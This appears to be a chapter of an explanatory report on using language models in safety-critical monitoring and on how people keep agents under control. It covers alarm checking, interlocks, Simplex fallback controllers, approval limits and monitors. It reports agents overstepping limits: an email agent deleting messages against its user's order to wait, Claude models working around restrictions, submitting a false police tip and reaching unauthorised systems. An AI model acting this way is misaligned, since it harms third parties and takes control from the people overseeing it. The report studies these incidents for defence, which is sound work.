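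The test didn't count the models' computing time. Of the first warnings that came between the first sign of danger and the accident, half left 1.7 seconds or less. Even the fastest model typically took 3.5 seconds to respond, so most of those warnings would have arrived after the accident. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) describes a faster design for spotting household hazards, in which a small model filters the video and passes only suspicious moments to a larger one. This design cut the delay from 6.25 seconds, the figure for conventional designs, to 3.10 seconds, but that is still too slow for many of these accidents. Constant checking is also expensive. Zhao and colleagues estimate that checking one camera every three seconds with Claude Opus 4.7 would cost about $12,000 a day.

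Intensive care gives a model more time, but the models did badly there too. In *RealICU* (Shen, Shen et al., 2026), senior physicians reviewed the full records of 94 patients and judged, at 930 moments, whether the patient was improving, stable or deteriorating. The models saw only the record up to that moment. They agreed with the physicians between 15.2% and 45.9% of the time, depending on the model and how the researchers organised the record, while random guessing would score 33%. Some disagreement was unavoidable because the physicians knew what happened next. But the models also tended to keep their early assessment of a patient after later evidence contradicted it, which is a serious fault in a monitor.

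A conventional model may predict patient deterioration better than either LLMs or clinicians. López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues (2026), in *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration*, trained a neural network on heart traces and clinical records to predict outcomes such as death or the need for a ventilator. They compared it with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four clinicians on 20 cases and four outcomes. The LLMs did worse than the network in five of eight comparisons, and the clinicians did worse in nine of sixteen. These results are only suggestive, because the sample was small and the LLMs didn't receive the heart traces. Both the LLMs and the clinicians improved when they could see the network's predictions.

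All these tests used recordings or simulated data, and none included the leading models of late 2026, which may do better. So far, little evidence supports relying on an LLM to raise the first alarm, and there is strong evidence against it when a danger leaves only seconds to respond.

An LLM can help raise the first alarm by writing the detector in advance. In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector*, Berghaus (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly edit a short program that looks for unusual patterns in sensor data. After each edit, a test harness scored the program on artificial faults, such as a frozen sensor, so nobody had to label real ones. One session took an hour and about 100 edits. On the main benchmark, TSB-AD, the resulting detectors ranked first more often than any published method in the comparison, including large neural networks, and they run without a GPU.

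The detectors' lead was less clear on a second benchmark, where KMeans, a much older method, was better on some measures of precision for single-sensor data. Engineers can read such a detector's whole program before using it, but they would still need to test it on real faults, because artificial faults include only the kinds somebody thought of.

### Giving a second opinion

False alarms are much less of a problem for a model that only checks alarms another detector has raised. In the example with one dangerous minute in 10,000, about one alarm in 106 is real, so danger is almost 100 times more common among the alarms than among all minutes. If a second monitor with the same error rates checks each alarm, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, about 47% of the alarms that pass both are real. However, the two together detect only 90% of dangers instead of 95%.

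Two monitors are more likely to make unrelated mistakes if they use different information. This is the best argument for including an LLM, which can read information that conventional detectors usually ignore. NEWS2, the standard score for spotting deteriorating patients in English hospitals, uses only vital signs. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* points out that it leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results. A doctor may also write in the notes that a patient's heart is racing because of a panic attack, which a heart-rate threshold cannot take into account.

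Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, tested this arrangement for sepsis. A conventional model, COMPOSER, scores each emergency patient's risk from vital signs, laboratory results and other structured data. If the score is high, the system raises an alarm immediately. If the score is borderline, an LLM searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. Ordinary software then ranks the possible diagnoses, and the system raises an alarm only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the LLM found a suspected bacterial infection.

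The table shows results from past patient records. The last column converts the researchers' false-alarm rates to a unit with 20 beds.

| System | Sepsis cases detected (%) | Alarms that were real (%) | False alarms per day, 20 beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone | 72.9 | 22.6 | 18 |
| LLM alone, reading notes | 34.4 | 35.1 | not given |
| COMPOSER with LLM | 72.1 | 52.9 | 4 |

COMPOSER combined with an LLM raised about three quarters fewer false alarms than COMPOSER alone and detected almost as many sepsis cases. The LLM was Mixtral 8x7B, an old open model that did badly on its own, so the improvement came from how the researchers used it. When the LLM looked only for signs of sepsis, without considering other diagnoses, 31.9% of the alarms were real.

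They then ran the system live in two emergency departments for six weeks. Among 754 patient visits, it detected 70.8% of sepsis cases, and 58.2% of its alarms were correct. This is much better evidence than an offline test because the notes were sometimes incomplete, as they are in practice. Two clinicians reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of those patients had a suspected bacterial infection, so many of the false alarms would still have been useful.

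These results may not hold elsewhere. More than one in six patients in the study had sepsis, and with a rarer condition, a larger share of the alarms would be false. The study measured only the accuracy of the alarms, not whether patients recovered faster or survived more often. Still, the evidence for using current models in monitoring is strongest for checking and explaining alarms.

This arrangement also reduces calls to the LLM. *VitalAgent* (Zhu, Jia et al., 2026) uses a conventional model to check a wearable heart monitor's signal every ten seconds. The model raises an alarm after detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, three times in a row, so confirmation takes 30 seconds. An LLM can then judge how urgent the alarm is. The LLM runs when the patient's condition changes, and every 200 seconds while a problem continues. The test recordings contain 32,475 ten-second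 segments but only 47 episodes of atrial fibrillation, so calling an LLM for every segment would be wasteful.

LLMs also don't get tired or bored, unlike a nurse at the end of a night shift. If the harness starts each check with a fresh context, earlier alarms can't make the model less responsive to a new one. But if the harness keeps the whole night's log in the context, the model can overlook the new reading among the old ones.

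### Advising the operator

Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, tested the use of a language model to decide how to respond to alarms in a simulated chemical plant. An ordinary alarm triggers the model, which receives a summary of the plant's condition, names the likely cause and chooses one action from a restricted list. It can change a target setting or switch on protective controls, for example, but it can't move a valve directly. A program checks each action before the plant carries it out.

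In 15 of the test's 39 episodes, a disturbance forced the plant to shut down if only its basic controls were running. Claude Sonnet 5 kept the plant within its safety limits in all 39, but so did the plant's expert-designed controls. A simple table of rules, using the same summary and actions as the model, also kept the plant safe. The model was better at diagnosis, identifying the cause in all 15 dangerous episodes, while the rule table did so in two. That comparison somewhat favors the model, which chose from 12 possible causes and got credit if any of its answers during an episode was right.

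A correct diagnosis is valuable to an operator, who may have to repair the fault. The case for letting the model act by itself is less clear. Alhazmi also tested two other models and Sonnet 5 with less reasoning. Across all four setups, the models intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes in which the plant needed no help. Most of these interventions did no harm, but one series shut the plant down. Each action in that series passed the checking program, which tested actions one at a time and did not detect that together they were draining a vessel.

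The models also had plenty of time. In one episode, the alarm sounded about three hours before the plant would have shut down. The simulator applied every action three minutes after the call, regardless of how long the model took. Even if they were fully independent, 39 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of 7%.

The information the harness put in the summary strongly affected Sonnet 5's performance. The model did nothing in three of nine episodes that called for a change in the product's composition, although the summary listed both the target and the current value. When Alhazmi added the difference between the two values, the model corrected the composition in all nine.

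A system that notices more of a patient's problems can also suggest more harmful treatments. Shen and colleagues asked models to assess patients and recommend treatments. GPT-5.4 identified at least one of the patient's urgent problems 51.0% of the time with the full record, and 86.7% of the time with an organised memory of recent readings, trends and important events. But the share of its recommendations that matched actions physicians had marked as dangerous also rose, from 29.8% to 47.3%.

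In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), an operator can ask a language model whether it is safe to raise the power of an experimental reactor system, and the harness adds the current sensor readings to the question. The operator makes the decision, but still has to judge whether the model's answer is correct and complete.

Omissions are easy to miss in fluent advice. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, had nine models answer a pilot's recorded radio calls in the controller's place. The models reliably reproduced the style of controllers' speech but often got the operational content wrong. In one exchange, the real controller ended radar service and told the pilot which airport tower to contact and on what frequency. One model replied only "Roger", after a run of similar replies earlier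 in the conversation. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's, it gave the right tower and frequency.

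## Human control of language-model agents in high-stakes work

An operator who only takes advice from a model can reject a bad suggestion. When an agent carries out its own decisions, people need other ways to control it. They can limit what it can do before it starts, approve each action before it happens, or interrupt it while it runs.

Permissions and interlocks can both limit an agent that runs the water tank, and neither needs anyone watching. A permission might let the agent's account read the level sensor and move the drain valve but not touch the pumps. An interlock is a device that physically prevents a dangerous combination. For example, a switch on the hatch of the drainage channel could cut power to the valve whenever a maintenance crew has the hatch open.

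### Faster than a person can react

Approval works only if requests arrive more slowly than a person can judge them. An operator who needs 10 seconds per request can handle six a minute. If the agent sends one request per second, 54 of the first 60 are still waiting after a minute, and the last of them waits nine minutes for an answer. The harness can make the agent pause for each approval, but the agent then takes at most six actions a minute, however fast the model is.

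The operator also has to keep reading the requests. If nearly all of them are harmless, the operator may start approving them out of habit, much as hospital staff stop responding to alarms that are usually false.

Interruption is limited by reaction time. People take about a quarter of a second to press a button when they expect a signal, and often more than a second when they don't. If an agent takes r actions per second, and a person needs s seconds to notice a problem and make the stop take effect, then about

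r × s

actions happen first. An agent that deletes five emails per second would delete 100 in the 20 seconds it might take somebody to notice and reach the computer. And if a single action does the damage, such as opening the drain onto a crew, a stop button is no use at all.

### Instructions that an agent can lose

In February 2026, an agent began deleting emails belonging to Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) identifies as a director of AI alignment and safety research at Meta. Yue was using OpenClaw, which runs an agent on the user's computer and connects it to services such as email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to".

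The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. When Yue connected it to her much larger main inbox, the emails filled the model's context, so the harness replaced the older history with a summary. The summary left out her instruction to wait. She typed several orders to stop, but they had no effect. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she had to run to the computer and end the program there.

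TechBriefly puts the loss at 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails. Yue's own explanation of the incident may be incomplete. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but might have missed one. A leftover instruction could have made the agent more likely to act once the instruction to wait was gone.

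In The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue calls the incident a "rookie mistake" and says weeks of success had made her overconfident. Her test was unlikely to reveal the fault because a small inbox probably never filled the context window.

A written instruction is weak because the model has to interpret it like any other text. The model can misread it, for example by taking an order to leave the main valve alone as permission to open the bypass. Another aim can also outweigh it. An agent told to prevent a flood might open the drain despite a note about the crew. Mouseli and Moayedi's small model moved locked files even with an accurate table of locks in its context. The harness can also drop the instruction, as apparently happened to Yue.

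An agent is more likely to lose a user's instruction the longer it runs, because each summary of its earlier context may leave the instruction out. If each summary has a 98% chance of keeping an instruction, the chance that it survives 35 summaries is 0.98^35, or about 49%. The software running the agent can prevent this by adding the user's standing instructions back in full after every summary, but the model could still misread them or give more weight to something else.

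Yue's orders to stop had the same weakness because they were also messages that the model had to read and obey. Ending the program worked because nothing was left to carry out the model's commands. Afterwards the agent apologized and wrote "It won't happen again", but the next summary could have dropped that promise too unless the harness stored it separately.

An email account can be set up to let the agent read and label messages but not delete them. Even if the instruction not to delete messages is no longer in the model's memory, the mail server blocks any attempt to do so. However, the agent also can't delete messages its user wants to get rid of. A less restrictive limit would let it move messages to a folder that only the user can empty.

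### Working around a restriction

Models also get past restrictions even when they still have all their instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites and servers, such as submitting a sensitive form and reaching data behind an access restriction. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

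Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. The cases therefore don't show how often models do this.

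Agents are also useful partly because they persist. If a web page fails to load, the user wants the agent to find the information elsewhere. But a refused request can look much like a broken page to the model, because both come back as failed tool calls. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make models less likely to persist after a refusal. Engineers can also have the harness label a refusal as a deliberate limit and end the task there.

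On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One was a Philadelphia police page that collected tips about unsolved murders, and the model filled in its form as if it might have information about a case. The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the false homicide tip on September 28, 72 days after its model submitted it. Anthropic told the police on October 7 according to *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026), or on October 8 according to Landymore. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Reviewing the model's actions afterwards could not have prevented the tip,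 because submitting a form takes only a moment. A harness that let the model fill in forms but not submit them would have prevented it.

A restriction may also exist only in the model's instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected, so nothing outside them enforced the restriction.

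The search for such cases shows how hard it is to supervise agents by reading their records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, using a first filter that flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other cases as severe. A person reading one flagged transcript per minute without a break would need more than 17 years. People can investigate the cases, but they depend on another model to find them.

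Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its new monitoring works reliably. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such monitor, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human, who can then investigate without having to act in time to stop it. The classifier can still miss things. Rijo reports that Anthropic's new tooling blocked every case in the October report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence that the tooling would block unfamiliar ones.

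### Handing over to a simpler controller

Blocking an action or ending a task is enough when nothing changes while the agent is stopped. But if an operator switches off the agent running the tank, water keeps flowing in, so something else has to take over.

Runtime assurance is a way to prepare for this. Its best-known form is the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the process, while a much simpler one, whose behavior engineers have verified, stands by. A small monitoring program checks the process many times per second and switches to the simple controller before the process reaches a state where that controller could no longer keep it safe.

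The switch therefore has to come some way before the danger. Suppose the tank's drain, once open, removes water faster than it can ever come in. As with the inlet valve in the earlier example, up to 6.1 seconds can pass before the valve has finished moving. If the tank never fills faster than r litres per second, the monitor has to open the drain when the room left in the tank falls to

6.1 × r litres

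At a maximum of 4 litres per second, that is 24.4 litres. While the tank has more room than this, a language model can run the valve. Even if the model takes 19 seconds to answer or gives an absurd answer, the tank won't overflow. Engineers can rely on this guarantee without showing that the model is reliable.

The engineers do have to show that the rest of the system is reliable. The level sensor has to be accurate, the valve has to open when the monitor signals it to, and the model must have no way to override the monitor. The engineers also need to know the maximum inflow. If it could reach 10 litres per second, the monitor would have to switch to the simple controller when the tank still had room for 61 litres. The simple controller would then take over even in the original example, where the tank had room for 60, and the model would have little left to do. The guarantee also covers only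 the danger that the engineers defined, so a model could waste water all day without triggering the switch.

A Simplex monitor tracks the state of the process, so it can detect problems that checks on single commands miss. In Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant, a program individually approved a series of actions that together drained a vessel. A monitor tracking the vessel's level might have taken over in time.

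Some systems have no simple controller that can make them safe. A car can usually brake to a stop, though stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous. An aircraft in trouble has to keep flying until it can land, which is not simple. In medicine, both giving a drug and withholding it can harm the patient.

The design also works only if a sensor can measure the danger and some action can still reverse it. It can't guard against a false murder tip, because no sensor can detect whether the tip is true and a controller can't retract it after investigators have read it. For actions like these, engineers can add a delay instead, for instance by holding outgoing forms for an hour so that a person can cancel them.

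### Work that leaves time to check

On December 8 and 10, 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove two routes on Mars that Claude had planned. A signal takes about twenty minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, so nobody can steer the rover from Earth, and people have to check the route before it sets off. If the rover's cameras showed a hazard, an order to stop would reach it about forty minutes later. At the average speed of the second drive, which covered 246 metres in two and a half hours, the rover would travel about 66 metres in that time.

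Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave Claude data and advice from years of rover driving. Claude studied orbital images, planned a path in ten-metre segments, critiqued and revised the path, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers then ran the plan through a simulation of the rover that checked more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route themselves and adjusted it at a narrow corridor, because ground-level images that Claude hadn't seen showed the sand ripples beside the corridor more clearly. On Mars, the rover's own navigation system steered around obstacles between the points Claude chose.

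The stakes were high, because a rover that gets stuck may never move again, as happened to NASA's Spirit in 2009. But the engineers could take as long as they needed, and they expect this method to halve route-planning time. The drives are good evidence that a model can save experts time on dangerous work that they then check. They are weak evidence of how reliable Claude would be without those checks, because the engineers corrected its plan, and even without the corrections, two successes would be compatible with a failure rate of 78%. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the route as created without input from human route planners, which is true of the first draft but not of the plan sent to Mars.

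Utah is testing a different arrangement, in which doctors check an AI system less often as it builds up a record. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. The system can only renew medicines that a licensed professional has already prescribed. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the system sends prescriptions to pharmacies by itself, and reviewers check a random sample of about 10%.

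The first stage can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If 250 renewals contain no errors, the error rate could still be 1.2% by the 3/n rule. Sampling continues the test but no longer protects most patients. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewers recognise every harmful one they see. A 10% sample would catch, on average, one of the ten harmful renewals in every 10,000, and the other nine would reach patients unchecked.

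In a letter on April 20, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which the state sent the next day. Whether 250 checked renewals are enough depends partly on the drug. A mistake with a skin cream usually causes less harm than one with diabetes medicine, so it would make sense to check more renewals of the diabetes medicine before letting the system work alone.

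### The dispute over autonomous weapons

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed publicly about how far the military could use Claude. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models "for any lawful purpose" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved.

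In a statement Anthropic published in February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He called the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine vital and accepted that fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defence, but wrote that the latter need guardrails that don't yet exist. He also wrote that the department had not accepted an offer of joint research on reliability.

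The department threatened to end Anthropic's contract. Emil Michael, the undersecretary of war, called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" and accused him of wanting to control the US military personally. According to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*, the department had also begun to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would bar defence contractors from using its software. The Spokesman-Review later reported that the government had made the designation and the company was fighting it in court.

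The two sides were partly answering different questions. Amodei's main claim is about whether the weapons would work as intended, which tests could in principle settle. Michael's complaint is about who should decide, which better models wouldn't resolve. His complaint has some merit, because elected governments normally decide how their armed forces fight, and a supplier that can forbid a lawful use has power that nobody voted to give it. But a lawful purpose doesn't make a weapon reliable. A model lawfully ordered to attack only enemy vehicles could still mistake an ambulance for one and attack it.

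The military case for leaving people out of a decision is strongest when there is no time to consult them. A missile flying at 300 metres per second and detected 6 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. An operator who takes 10 seconds to approve a response uses half of that time. A language model that takes 19 seconds uses nearly all of it, so it would be a poor choice for this job even if its judgement were perfect. For decades, warships have carried guns that use radar and conventional software to engage incoming missiles automatically.

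With slower targets, a model has time to reason, but so does a person. A drone that circles over an area for an hour can usually wait for an operator's approval, unless the enemy jams its radio link. In that case, the drone could hold its fire, which is simple and often safe. Engineers can also enforce some limits outside the model, such as an area and a time window outside which the weapon can't fire. They can't do the same for the most important limit, that the target must be legitimate, because enforcing it depends on recognising what the target is.

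The tests of civilian systems in late 2025 and early 2026 support Amodei's judgement of the models of that time. Those models often answered questions about images without using the images, and they failed inconsistently on repeated tasks. Models have improved since, so the judgement needs fresh evidence, which will be harder to get for weapons than for cars. Waymo can count failures over millions of miles of ordinary traffic, but an enemy will look for whatever deceives a weapon and use it, so a low failure rate in trials may not last in combat.
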